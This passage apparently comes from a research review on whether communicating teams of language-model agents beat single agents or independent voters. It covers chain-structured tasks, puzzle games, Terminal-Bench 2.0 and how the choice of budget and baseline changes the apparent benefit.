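In the last row's task, each step needs the previous step's answer. If the facts are spread over the team, the agents have to exchange a message at almost every step, and adding agents saves no time in the worst case. The FRAMES and MuSiQue questions have a similar chain structure, so it is unsurprising that dividing them among workers did not help. But a team may be the only way to solve even this kind of task when the input is too long for one agent to read.

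Communicating teams fare much better when compared with independent voters. On the even-or-odd task, N communicating agents need a number of steps proportional to log N. If voters get only that many steps, the number of voters needed grows faster than any power of N, even though each voter sees the whole string. A team can therefore far outperform independent voters in the same amount of time, even if it has no advantage in total computation over one agent that works for longer.

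These results concern what some suitable network could do. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested existing Llama models, which followed hand-written rules for what to send and when. On the even-or-odd task, the communicating teams' lead over majority voting grew with the length of the strings. The experiment shows that the models could carry out a good protocol, but it doesn't show that they would have invented one.

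### Why the results differ

The structure of the task explains much of the disagreement. Messages helped most when they carried observations that the receiver lacked, and least when every agent could work out the answer from the same question. It may also matter whether the receiver can check the messages it receives. In the puzzle-game experiments of Park and colleagues, none of 64 single agents solved the game LP85, but 65% of communicating teams of five did. Giving a single agent the whole team's allowance of moves, five times the usual number, never raised its success rate above 10%.

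Teams in the puzzle games could see whether an idea cleared a level. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where the available feedback may not show which partial solution is better, teams of two did no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that agents need reliable feedback to build on one another's progress. This would also fit the result for the programming pairs, who couldn't inspect each other's code. But the tasks differ in other ways, and members of the communicating teams were each asked to claim a distinct approach, so some of their advantage may have come from trying different approaches.

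The choice of budget unit matters because messages can reduce the use of one resource while increasing the use of another. If each lookup of a hidden function were a laboratory experiment, a message board that made eight lookups as useful as 32 would be valuable even if it doubled the number of tokens. Someone with plenty of data but few tokens might prefer to give one agent more lookups.

The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent effect of communication. With 1,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 3.0 points lower than a single agent but 5.5 points higher than the ensemble, whose workers never exchanged messages. The comparison with the ensemble is closer to a test of communication, although the ensemble also used a higher temperature and a different way of choosing its answer. Debate's advantage there seems to conflict with the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that silent voters usually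 match or beat debaters. But debaters in the thinking-token experiment could read one another's answers without using thinking tokens, while in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment each message debaters read left them less room for thinking.
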